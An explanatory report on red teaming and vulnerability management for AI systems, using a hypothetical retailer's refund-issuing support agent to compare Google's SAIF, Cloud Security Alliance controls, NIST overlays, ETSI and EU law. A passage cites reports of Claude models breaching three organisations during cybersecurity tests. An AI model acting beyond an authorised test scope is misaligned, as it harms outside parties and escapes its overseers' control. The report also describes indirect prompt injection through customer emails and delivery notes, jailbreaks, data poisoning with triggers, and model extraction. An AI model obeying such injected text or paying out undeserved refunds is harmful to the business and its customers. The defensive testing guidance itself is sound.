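# Red teaming and vulnerability management as assurance controls for AI systems

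## What is an assurance control, and what does it assure in an AI system?

Red teaming and vulnerability management are practices for checking the security of a computer system. A red team attacks its own organisation's system, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Vulnerability management is the continuing work of finding flaws, rating them, fixing them and testing again. Companies that build AI models, or products on top of them, have adopted both practices from ordinary software security.

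Security engineers distinguish measures that stop attacks from measures that check whether those defences work. A login page that rejects wrong passwords is a preventive control. Testing whether someone can get past that page is an assurance control, because it blocks nothing but gives the organisation evidence about whether the page works. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) compares security assurance to quality assurance in a factory, where inspectors check both the finished goods and the processes that made them.

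Definitions of assurance differ on how much confidence it should give. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one definition of *security assurance* is "grounds for confidence" that a system's intended controls are effective. The definition of *System Assurance* is much stronger, requiring justified confidence that the system works as intended and "is free of exploitable vulnerabilities". A team can collect grounds for confidence in a login page by attacking it. To show that a whole system has no exploitable flaw, the team would have to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For a product built on an AI model, testing can meet only the weaker definition.

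### Google's Secure AI Framework

Several bodies have published security frameworks for AI. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a convenient starting point because it treats assurance as a separate category. Google introduced SAIF in 2023 as a public version of the framework it used internally, according to its *Why SAIF?*. Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, write that SAIF matches 15 risks to controls and that Google has contributed parts of it to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project.

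Most SAIF controls address particular risks. Google's *Controls*, which catalogues them, lists input filtering against only one risk, prompt injection. It lists four assurance controls against every risk: red teaming, vulnerability management, threat detection and incident response management. Google assigns all four to both "model creators", who train models, and "model consumers", who build products on them, so a company that rents its model still has to do its own testing.

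In its SAIF catalogue, Google defines red teaming as finding security and privacy improvements through "self-driven adversarial attacks on AI infrastructure and products". It defines vulnerability management as proactively and continually testing and monitoring production systems for "security and privacy regressions". A regression is a protection that has stopped working. This definition of vulnerability management is narrower than common usage because it leaves out repair. Grzelak and colleagues treat repair as a separate activity, remediation, which uses the assurance teams' findings. Their list of assurance functions differs slightly from SAIF's because they merge detection with response and add threat intelligence, the study of who the attackers are and how they work.

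They also describe how the functions support one another. Threat intelligence analysts learn of a technique that criminals are using and pass it to the red team, which tries it on the company's own systems. If the technique works, the vulnerability management team builds an automatic test for the flaw and engineers repair it. The detection team also learns whether it noticed the attack. Automatic scanning helps the red team in turn by clearing out common flaws, which leaves the team free to look for new ones.

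Matching red teaming to "all" risks means only that a red team could in principle uncover any of the 15. A particular exercise covers whatever the team chose to attack, and the catalogue gives no order of priority. SAIF also places some testing outside assurance. It lists "adversarial training and testing", which aims to make a model more robust against hostile inputs, among the model controls.

### The parts of an AI system

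Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. Each part has characteristic flaws, and Google's *Risks* illustrates most of them with real cases.

Data matters more in AI systems than in ordinary software because a model's behaviour comes largely from patterns it learnt in training. An attacker who can change the training data can therefore change the model's behaviour. This attack is called data poisoning. A poisoned model may work normally until a trigger appears in its input. Researchers have shown that they could poison popular sources of training data at minimal cost.

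Infrastructure covers the hardware, storage and software used to train a model and serve it to users. Its flaws are the most familiar to a conventional security team. TorchServe, a widely used tool for serving models, had critical flaws that let attackers run their own code on the server. Researchers found that models hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ran on shared infrastructure, so one malicious model could tamper with the others.

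The model itself consists of code and weights, the numbers that training produces. One typical flaw is memorisation, in which a model may reveal names, addresses or other private details from its training data when given the right query.

The application is the product around the model. Many applications now give the model tools, which are functions it can use to look things up or take actions. People usually call such an application an agent. A typical flaw is a tool that acts on any request without checking who sent it or whether the contents make sense.

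### A support agent that issues refunds

Consider a hypothetical retailer whose customer-support agent is built on another company's model. When a customer sends an email, the retailer's software combines it with the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends the text to the model provider over an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. One tool looks up orders, and another issues refunds up to a limit.

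Real designs are close to this. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) includes the code for a returns agent that calculates refunds and writes them to a database. *SAIF in the real world* (Chuvakin and Stone) describes a hypothetical agent like it, "SupportBot 3000", at a growing online shop. It compares the agent with an internal assistant for new staff and a public chatbot, and rates the risk from prompt injection highest for the agent because its actions have real-world consequences.

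The retailer can inspect the system prompt, the application code, the tools' permissions, the order database and the logs of the model's inputs and outputs. Only the provider can inspect the training data, the weights and the servers that run the model, and the retailer knows only what the provider publishes about its internal tests. The retailer can still test the model by sending it inputs and checking the outputs. If it downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines, it would also become responsible for the security of storage and serving, but it usually still couldn't inspect the original training data.

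Cloud contracts divide responsibility roughly along this line. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) explains that Google red-teams its own Gemini models and patches the managed services on which they run, with no action from customers. Customers have to monitor their own AI applications and respond to incidents in them. The provider does not know that the retailer's agent can pay out money, nor does the retailer know what the model learnt in training. Flaws can also arise from interactions between components, so Grzelak and colleagues call for adversarial tests of the whole system in a realistic simulated environment, as well as separate tests of each component.

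Saboo and Dong recommend enforcing limits such as the retailer's refund limit in ordinary code outside the model, where the same input always gives the same result. They advise against relying on an instruction in the system prompt, because an attacker may get the model to ignore it and a model update may change how closely the model follows it.

That is sound advice, and their sample code also shows why somebody should attack the result. It comes with four automatic tests, one of which confirms that the code blocks an oversized refund. But the rule being tested only checks whether the permitted amount appears as text in the database command. It does not compare the two amounts as numbers, so a larger sum containing the same digits would get through. This is demonstration code and not a fair basis for judging a real product, but it illustrates why a red team looks for cases that the test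 writers did not anticipate. Google's training exercise *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity* has developers fit a customer-service agent with filters, restrict it to one dataset, and then red-team it to verify the controls.

### Five kinds of checking

People in the field use "testing" for several activities that start from different material and end in different documents. The retailer might pay for any of these:

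| Activity | What it takes in | What it produces | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | An inventory of software and settings, and a database of known flaws | A list of matches | An outdated library in the email software |
| Penetration testing | A target, a scope and a fixed period for skilled testers | Flaws that the testers exploited, with proof | A way into the refund tool without a staff login |
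| Red teaming | An attacker's goal and likely methods | Routes to the goal, and a record of whether defenders noticed | An email that obtains a refund nobody owes |
| Benchmark evaluation | A fixed set of inputs and a scoring rule | A score that allows comparison between models | The share of 500 standard hostile emails that the model resists |
| Audit | A standard or policy, and the organisation's records | A finding on whether practice matches the standard | Confirmation that the quarterly tests took place |

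Sources draw the boundaries between types of security testing differently. Chuvakin and Stone list penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and red teaming separately, while Curry and Beanish place scanning and penetration testing together inside Google's vulnerability management programme. Google Cloud also sells "virtual red teaming", which runs millions of simulated attacks against a digital copy of a customer's cloud environment, with no human attacker taking part. Because the name of a test is a poor guide to what it covered, a customer who receives a report should look at the test's inputs.

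A benchmark score and a red-team finding are especially easy to confuse because both may be percentages. A benchmark uses the same inputs for every model, and they don't change over time. A red team changes its approach as soon as an attack fails, as a real attacker would, which makes its findings more realistic but harder to compare.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is one of two classes of attack on language models that come up constantly in this work. It places text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the retailer's standing instructions and the customer's email as one stretch of text. Google's *Risks* calls the boundary between instructions and material to read "blurry". The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives in an email, web page or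 document that the model reads. Images can also carry injections.

Indirect injection is the main worry for the retailer, since its agent works from strangers' emails. Mandiant (2026), Google's security consulting business, describes attacks shifting away from direct chat prompts and towards indirect injection and compromised suppliers. It says a single poisoned data source can give an intruder a way in through a trusted agent.

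A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. Security teams disagree about whether every jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. Google classes jailbreaks as one type of prompt injection, and the techniques do overlap. The distinction is still useful because a jailbreak defeats restrictions, usually set by the model provider, while an injected email to the support agent may ask for nothing that a safeguard would flag as harmful. Issuing refunds is the agent's job. This refund is an attack because the customer had no right to it, which only the retailer's records can show.

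### How AI systems differ from conventional software

A conventional program given the same input in the same state normally does the same thing, so an engineer can rely on a passing test of that case. Large language models can respond differently to an identical prompt from one run to the next. Grzelak and colleagues conclude that a few favourable results therefore give less assurance than they would for ordinary code. Suppose that each attempt with a hostile email has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. A tester who sends it 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing the attack succeed (0.99 to the power of 20). An attacker who sends it 500 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of possible emails also has no practical limit, and Grzelak and colleagues point out that testing a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on another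 input that an attacker has crafted.

The specification is also looser. A program can check the rule "Never pay more than the limit". "Treat customers fairly and use good judgement about damaged goods" is closer to what the retailer wants from its agent, but people can disagree about what it requires. If a customer invents a touching story and gets a refund within the limit, one tester might record a successful attack and another a lenient decision of the kind that human staff make every day. Somebody has to settle such cases before testing starts, or the number of failures will depend on who counts them. As a partial remedy, Grzelak and colleagues suggest using a second AI model to judge the output against a detailed description of the desired result. They add that an attack may pass through the first model's output and mislead the judge as well.

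Flaws in a language model are also harder to repair. When a conventional program has a flaw, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and ship a patch. A model's tendency to obey a stranger's email is spread across its weights, with no faulty line to correct. The provider can retrain the model, but that may change other behaviour too. Curry and Chuvakin call prompt injection "the new SQL injection", after an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks are easy to carry out, but programmers long ago learnt to prevent SQL injection by sending a database its commands and its data separately, and language models have no equally dependable way to keep the two apart. The retailer can add filters, but Google accepts in *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* that "no detector catches every injection attempt" and adds fixed rules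 outside the model to limit the damage.

The retailer can fix some parts of the support agent with discrete patches. It can update a library, correct the code that enforces the refund limit or remove a permission the agent does not need, and then test each change in the ordinary way. Fixing a behavioural flaw usually just makes an attack work less often, so Grzelak and colleagues are optimistic when they write that remediation permanently addresses the issues found, including those in AI models, though the description is fair for a library update. Any reduction in successful attacks may also be lost when the provider moves its customers to a new version of the model, so the retailer has to run its tests again then, even if it has changed nothing itself.

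## What do the security frameworks and laws require?

AI security frameworks and laws differ on how often a company such as the retailer must test its system and who may do the testing. Most frameworks are voluntary and bind a company only if a customer writes them into a contract or the company wants a certificate that depends on them.

The most detailed is the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the first release in 2025. Each control has a code, such as TVM-07 for the seventh control on threat and vulnerability management, and a specification of one or two sentences. Separate documents list what auditors should check at each kind of company. They include the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for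 Model Providers (MP)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*.

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' security, has drafted requirements for AI security that include one on assessments such as red teaming. NIST (2026) has outlined how its general catalogue of security controls would apply to predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes such as machine failures. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Two EU laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, are mandatory for the companies they cover.

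| Requirement | Who must act | What must be tested | How often | By whom | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, TVM-03 | Model and application providers | All the assets they manage | At least monthly | Not specified; automatic scanners qualify | Scan results and metrics |
| Cloud Security Alliance, TVM-07 | Model and application providers | Their own systems, including AI-specific attacks | "Periodic", with no interval | Independent third parties | Test report and the status of each fix |
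| Cloud Security Alliance, MDS-06 | Model providers | Each model | When models change or new attacks appear | Not specified | Threat model and test documents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, A&A-02 | Model and application providers | The controls relevant to their role | At least annually | Independent assessors | Assessment report |
| HITRUST (draft) | Organisations seeking certification for AI security | The AI system, including AI-specific threats | Before a new model or significantly changed infrastructure, then at least annually | Not specified | Security reports, which an assessor samples |
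| NIST, RA-05 (outline) | Organisations using predictive AI | The system and its machine-learning components | At deployment, after significant model or pipeline changes, and at risk-based intervals | Not specified | Scan reports |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and system operators | Whatever developers release and operators deploy | Before release, before deployment and after major updates | Independent testers, as a recommendation | Findings that developers share with operators, as a recommendation |
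| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations with an AI management system | The AI system | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Documented test measures and criteria |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Performance and resistance to attack | Before sale or first use, and during development as appropriate | Not specified | Dated and signed test reports |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model | No fixed interval | Not specified | Documented adversarial tests |
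| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | The product's security | "Regular", with no interval | Not specified | Technical documentation and a list of components |

### Who has to test which part

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) divides duties among five roles: model providers; application providers; cloud service providers, which supply the infrastructure; orchestrated service providers, which run platforms where businesses use and govern models; and AI customers, which use AI products in their own organisations. The retailer built the support agent, so it is an application provider and has to test the agent, even if it thinks of itself as the model provider's customer.

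A control is worded the same way for model providers and application providers, but auditors look for different evidence from each. TVM-07, for example, requires both to have independent third parties carry out penetration tests. At a model provider, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for specialised tests or red teaming against three attacks on models: inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's outputs; extraction, which copies a model by studying its answers; and evasion, which uses altered inputs to make a model give a wrong result. At an application provider, it tells them to look for tests of the user-facing product for prompt injection and common web flaws, such as one that lets a customer see somebody else's order by changing the order number in a request.

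Version 1.1 also keeps a domain of 13 controls on model security, which Bregkou presents as a main difference from the Alliance's older matrix for cloud computing. Under MDS-02, a provider scans model files for vulnerabilities at each stage of the service and each time the files change hands. MDS-06 covers analysis of the attacks a particular model is vulnerable to, with red-team exercises for the highest priorities. MDS-07 calls for hardening the model against those attacks. The auditor checks test results to see whether the hardening worked, and also checks whether somebody approved any loss of performance it caused.

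Several controls cover information that one company must give another. For MDS-06, the Cloud Security Alliance instructs auditors to assess how a model provider shares what it knows about threats with downstream companies. For MDS-02, auditors confirm that the provider tells those companies about vulnerabilities and the steps for fixing them. A provider must also give customers guidance on which security duties are theirs. This would help the retailer, but the controls do not specify how much detail the provider must share, so a short summary might satisfy an auditor and still be of little use to the retailer's red team.

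STA-11 goes further by requiring service agreements to include a right to audit and to third-party assessment. A bank that spends heavily with a model provider might obtain such a clause, but a retailer that buys access on standard terms probably won't. Even a right to audit may not cover attacks on the provider's servers.

ETSI assigns this work to fewer roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys it. The retailer is both, because it built and runs the agent. Under EN 304 223, developers must put what they release through a security assessment, and operators must test systems before deploying them, with the developers' support. Both must also publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports.

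The Coalition for Secure AI, the industry project to which Google contributed parts of SAIF, maintains a Risk Map that links risks to controls and to the roles, or "personas", responsible for them. The coalition promotes a four-phase method for using the map by Omar Santos, a co-chair of its governing board. The method starts with a risk assessment for each persona and then builds security work into software development and operations. The Risk Map helps a company choose controls, but the table omits both it and Google's SAIF because neither sets an interval for testing or prescribes a tester or record.

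### When a test falls due

The Alliance's matrix sets its shortest testing interval for the kind of testing least likely to find flaws specific to AI. TVM-03 requires companies to look for vulnerabilities on the assets they manage at least once a month. The retailer could meet this requirement by running a scanner over its servers and software libraries, which would find outdated email software but wouldn't test how the agent handles a hostile email. Prompt injection comes under the penetration tests in TVM-07, which the matrix requires only to be "periodic".

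Other controls fill part of this gap. TVM-05 requires companies to update their detection tools at least weekly, and auditors of an application provider such as the retailer also check that its own rules for spotting prompt injection are regularly updated. AIS-05 requires a testing strategy for new systems, upgrades and new versions. Under this control, the Cloud Security Alliance expects model providers to test models and APIs automatically and continuously, and to record what changed since the previous version. It also expects regular red teaming of the filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but again states no interval.

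The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) advises companies to set the frequency of independent assessments by risk, giving priority to applications that handle sensitive data, make autonomous decisions or face the public. The support agent does all three. The guidelines also call for extra assessments after significant changes, such as a new model or a security incident.

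HITRUST's draft requires an organisation to assess the system before deploying a new model, before deploying new or significantly modified supporting infrastructure, and at least annually after that. Suppose the retailer gives its agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, which an attacker could use to redirect parcels. The model is the same, and it is doubtful whether a new tool counts as supporting infrastructure, so on a narrow reading the retailer could wait almost a year before testing it. If the model provider updates a model without changing its API name, the retailer may learn of the change only after customers are using the new version, too late to assess it before deployment.

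NIST's proposed wording for RA-05, its control on vulnerability monitoring and scanning, is broader because it includes significant changes to the "pipeline", the chain of steps that carries data into and out of a model. But it is hard to judge in advance which changes are significant. Elsewhere in the same outline, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves, so a team that tests only changes that look large could miss some that matter. ETSI's approach has the same weakness because it has developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, which requires someone to decide which updates are major.

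### Who does the testing, and what an auditor sees

Only some of these texts require independent testers. TVM-07 requires independent third parties. For the yearly assessment under A&A-02, the Cloud Security Alliance asks for assessors who have AI expertise and are independent of the teams that develop and operate the system. It also asks for methods that include adversarial testing "where applicable". ETSI recommends but doesn't require independent testers with relevant skills. HITRUST's draft leaves the choice of testers open, so the retailer's own engineers could do the work.

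Some requirements also leave the kind of test open. HITRUST gives red teaming and penetration testing as examples of a security assessment, but any assessment that considers AI-specific threats can meet the requirement. HITRUST classes the requirement as "detective" and as "decision support", which fits the idea of an assurance control. Its cited sources include the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The Top 10's advice on prompt injection includes regular penetration tests that treat the model as an untrusted user. For the retailer, this would mean checking what happens to orders and refunds if the model does everything an attacker tells it to.

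An assessor who visits the retailer months after the tests has to rely on records. HITRUST has assessors examine the policy, the procedure, whether the organisation carried out the work, how it measures the work, and how it manages the problems that turn up. To confirm that the work was carried out, the assessor samples security reports and checks their dates and what the organisation did about the results. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for the latest penetration test report and tracks every finding in it to closure or mitigation.

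These checks would catch a company that never tested or that ignored its results, but they are less likely to catch a poor test. A report that the retailer's agent resisted every attack could be based on 20 attempts by a student or 20,000 by a specialist team. Guidance for NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which myctrl.tools reproduces, recommends recording the range of test conditions along with the results. It also suggests using red teams to look for mismatches between a system's claimed and actual performance. If the retailer follows this advice, an auditor can at least see how thorough the testing was.

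The Alliance's audit instructions contain errors. TVM-08 covers the schedule for fixing vulnerabilities, but its first audit step concerns detecting them at least monthly, which is the subject of TVM-03. The check on repair deadlines for application providers appears under TVM-03 instead, with 15 days for critical flaws as an example. The steps seem to be swapped. An auditor who works through both controls will still cover both subjects, but one who samples only TVM-08 could approve a company that finds flaws every month and has no deadline for repairing them. The notes for MDS-13, on safe file formats for models, are in the model providers' guidelines but describe the duties of orchestrated service providers. Auditors will need to apply professional judgement, as the Alliance instructs, to work around these errors.

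### NIST's planned overlays

NIST publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, which many organisations already use. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular kind of system. It can add guidance, change the wording, or fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as the interval between scans. In January 2026, NIST set out plans for an introductory volume and four overlays, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for discussion.

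The outline has two example uses: a model that reads sensor data to predict when equipment will fail, and one that screens job applicants' CVs. NIST sets the scanning interval for control RA-05 and adds that organisations should adapt their scanning to model files and to machine-learning libraries, which developers update often. Control SA-11(02) has developers track threats and vulnerabilities affecting the model, its data and the tools used to build it. NIST assumes that developers will use the same methods whether the organisation trains the model itself or buys it from a vendor.

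CA-08 covers penetration tests of a system, and SA-11(05) covers those that its developer performs. Both appear only in a list of controls proposed for inclusion, with no guidance on applying them to AI. That doesn't show that NIST considers them unimportant, because the controls it works out in detail are only examples and the whole document is provisional. The overlays build on NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which includes scanning but not CA-08. Unless the final overlay adds penetration testing, an organisation could apply both the standard set and the overlay in full without hiring anyone to attack its model.

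The project has fallen behind its timetable. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target for the first two drafts to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. In early December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. NIST had planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

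On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September had instructed US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier publications, so anyone searching for the overlays will need both names. The new name does not imply a change in the systems covered.

None of this gives the retailer a text to follow yet. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes AI agents as systems that make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision, which fits the support agent. The overlay for agents is the last of the planned volumes. Even when it appears, most companies will be free to ignore it, because NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them.

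### What the Alliance's mapping counts

A company that already follows one framework will want to know how much work a second one adds. The Alliance compared each of its 247 controls with five other frameworks and sorted them by whether the other framework has an equivalent. Bregkou reports these totals:

| Framework | Full equivalent | Partial equivalent | No equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German government catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
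| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The comparison shows how much of the Alliance's matrix each framework covers, but not how much of each framework the matrix covers. A company that implements all 247 controls cannot infer from the figure of 50 what share of the AI Act it has met, because the Act may contain duties that have no counterpart in the matrix.

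Every control also has the same weight, so automatic lock screens for laptops and clock synchronisation each add as much to the total as independent penetration testing. Frameworks that concentrate on AI and leave ordinary IT security to other standards therefore score badly. Bregkou gives this explanation for the results for NIST, which leaves data centres and encryption keys to SP 800-53. She also counts 97 of the 104 gaps in AIUC-1 as deliberate exclusions and rates its alignment "High", although it fully covers only 28% of the matrix. That rating is reasonable, but it is based on a judgement about which gaps matter, not on the totals.

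AIUC-1 has no full gaps in threat and vulnerability management, the domain that contains penetration testing and scanning. A company choosing between frameworks for its red team should compare that domain alone rather than the totals. It should then read the texts, since two controls can be counted as a match even though one requires a test every month and the other lets the company choose the date.

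### Duties under European law

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Article 9 explicitly requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service. The legal category "high-risk" includes listed uses, such as screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. An agent that answers customers' emails and refunds their orders would not normally be high-risk.

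The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

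The retailer's model provider may well fall under Article 55, but its tests for that purpose will address much larger risks than a dishonest refund. The provider could comply in full without testing whether an email can persuade a shop's agent to pay out money, so its compliance doesn't count as a test of the retailer's product.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies place on the EU market, whether or not they contain AI. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to test their products' security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and run a policy for coordinated disclosure. A high-risk AI system that meets this Act's essential requirements, and whose manufacturer declares this in the product's EU paperwork, will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Act probably does not apply to the retailer if it runs the agent only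 as a service on its own website, but the retailer would be a manufacturer if it sold the agent to other shops as software to install.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

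This duty begins with evidence of a real attack, so a flaw that only the company's own red team has exploited does not trigger it. The AI Act's reporting duties begin later still, when a serious incident involves harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and providers of high-risk systems will have to report theirs to national authorities. Neither law requires a company to tell the authorities about every successful attack in a red-team exercise. This is reasonable, because a central store of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for criminals, but regulators will learn of many weaknesses only if they ask for the test records.

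### Which texts set a pass mark

None of these requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. Several require only that a test take place and that the company respond to the results. These include the Alliance's controls on scanning and penetration testing, NIST's RA-05, ETSI's testing provisions, Article 55 and HITRUST's draft, which requires an organisation to take the "appropriate" measures that the results make necessary. If the retailer's red team obtains an undeserved refund with half of its emails, the retailer has still met the testing part of that requirement as long as the test happened on time. The assessor must then decide whether the retailer's response was adequate, with no numerical threshold to apply.

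Most of the fixed numbers in these frameworks and laws are intervals or deadlines. An auditor can fail a company for scanning every two months instead of every month, or for sending an early warning on the third day. These limits are easy to check and help keep a security programme running, but a test done on time may still be of poor quality.

Other texts require the company to set its own pass criteria. AIS-05 in the Alliance's matrix calls for acceptance criteria for new systems and versions. Under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations document how they will verify an AI system and specify the criteria they will use. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. In its outline for SA-15(01), NIST says organisations are not expected to deploy models that fail the organisation's own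 quality metrics, which may include resilience against known types of attack.

Setting a threshold in advance stops a team from deciding that 8% was acceptable after seeing a result of 8%. But it does not make two companies comparable. One retailer might require its agent to resist 99% of a set of hostile emails while a competitor requires only 90% on an easier set, and both could satisfy AIS-05.

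The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a common standard. From December 2027, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. The requirement is strict, but makers of ordinary software can meet it by patching the flaws they know about before release. It is harder to apply to products that contain a language model, because nobody has a dependable way to prevent prompt injection. If that weakness itself counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, it is difficult to see how anyone could sell an agent that reads emails from strangers. If only specific, demonstrated attacks count, a manufacturer could block those attacks and release the product with the underlying weakness intact. Limiting the rule to known vulnerabilities also gives companies a reason not to look for them, which may be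 why the Act also requires regular testing.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard instead lists pass-or-fail statements for a tester to verify, sorted into three levels of rigour. This format works well for design choices, such as whether the retailer's refund tool checks the limit in code outside the model. A model's behaviour is harder to judge this way, because a tester who has to verify that an agent resists prompt injection must still decide how many attacks to attempt and how many successful ones to tolerate.

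## How is a red-team exercise on an AI system planned and run?

A red team's plan for an exercise sets out what the team is protecting and from whom, which systems the testers may touch, how many attacks to attempt, and how many successes to tolerate. Published guides divide the exercise into different steps but follow the same general order. *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes four steps. *AI security testing*, from the OWASP AI Exchange project, has eight, beginning with objectives and ending with a retest after repairs. OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which was open for public comment in mid-2026, also has eight, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it.

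### Assets, attackers and routes in

The team begins with what the organisation could lose. At the retailer, an attacker could take money through the refund tool or customers' private details through the order-lookup tool. The team describes each harm precisely enough that someone can check afterwards whether it happened. "The agent refunds an order that the refund policy excludes" is better than "An attacker manipulates the agent", because anyone with the policy and the payment records can check it. The second description is too vague, since it would also cover an email that only changes the style of the agent's replies.

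A threat model describes who might cause these harms and by what route. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to list the agents, tools and data sources in a system, and every place where outside text comes in. At the retailer, outside text comes in through the body of an email and through the delivery notes and names that customers enter. The order-lookup tool later passes these notes and names to the model as if they were the retailer's own data. A team that sent only hostile emails would not test that route.

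Checklists help a team notice threats it would otherwise miss. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers risks such as permission escalation, memory manipulation and compromised suppliers, and has 12 threat categories, according to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Red Teaming*. Not all of them will apply to the retailer's agent. It works alone, so the team can skip attacks on messages between agents, as long as it records why.

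### Permission, limits and containment

The retailer can authorise attacks on its own agent, but not on the model provider's servers or the company that processes its payments. It should ask the provider before sending thousands of hostile messages through the API, because the provider may mistake them for real abuse and suspend the account. OpenAI switched off account bans for UK government staff when they tested its safeguards, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

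The plan also needs stop conditions. The retailer's team might stop if a real customer's details appear, if real money moves or if any traffic leaves the test environment. One named person should have the authority to halt the exercise without approval from anyone else.

In 2026, badly configured tests reached organisations that had never agreed to take part. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports one set of cases. Testing how well a model can attack computers differs from attacking a shop's support agent, but a red team that uses an AI agent as its attacker runs the same risk.

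The network should therefore enforce the scope, because an instruction in the prompt is not enough, as with the refund limit. A firewall that blocks every address except the target's works whatever the model does. Before the exercise, somebody should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The test passwords should work only on the target. The retailer's permission doesn't cover a company that the test reaches by accident, so the plan should also specify who will tell that company, and how quickly.

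Containment conflicts somewhat with realism. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. The retailer can follow most of this recommendation by testing a copy of its agent that has the real settings but uses invented customers and a stand-in payment service, which records refunds without paying them. The copy will lack anything that depends on outside companies, such as a bank's fraud checks, and the team's report should list those differences.

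### How much the testers may know

Testers can work with only what an outside user has, which at the retailer is an email address to write to. This shows what a stranger could achieve in the same time, but the testers will spend much of that time guessing how the system works, and a real attacker may have longer. The OWASP manual has a separate phase for working this out. One technique is to infer which family of models a product uses from how it refuses unsafe requests.

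A team that has the system prompt, the code and the logs can start with the likely weak points and see why an attack failed. For example, if the agent replies that it could not process a refund, only the log shows whether the model resisted the attack, a filter removed part of the email, or the refund tool blocked a payment that the model tried to make. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the log as part of the test and counts a second finding if an attack works but the log doesn't show how.

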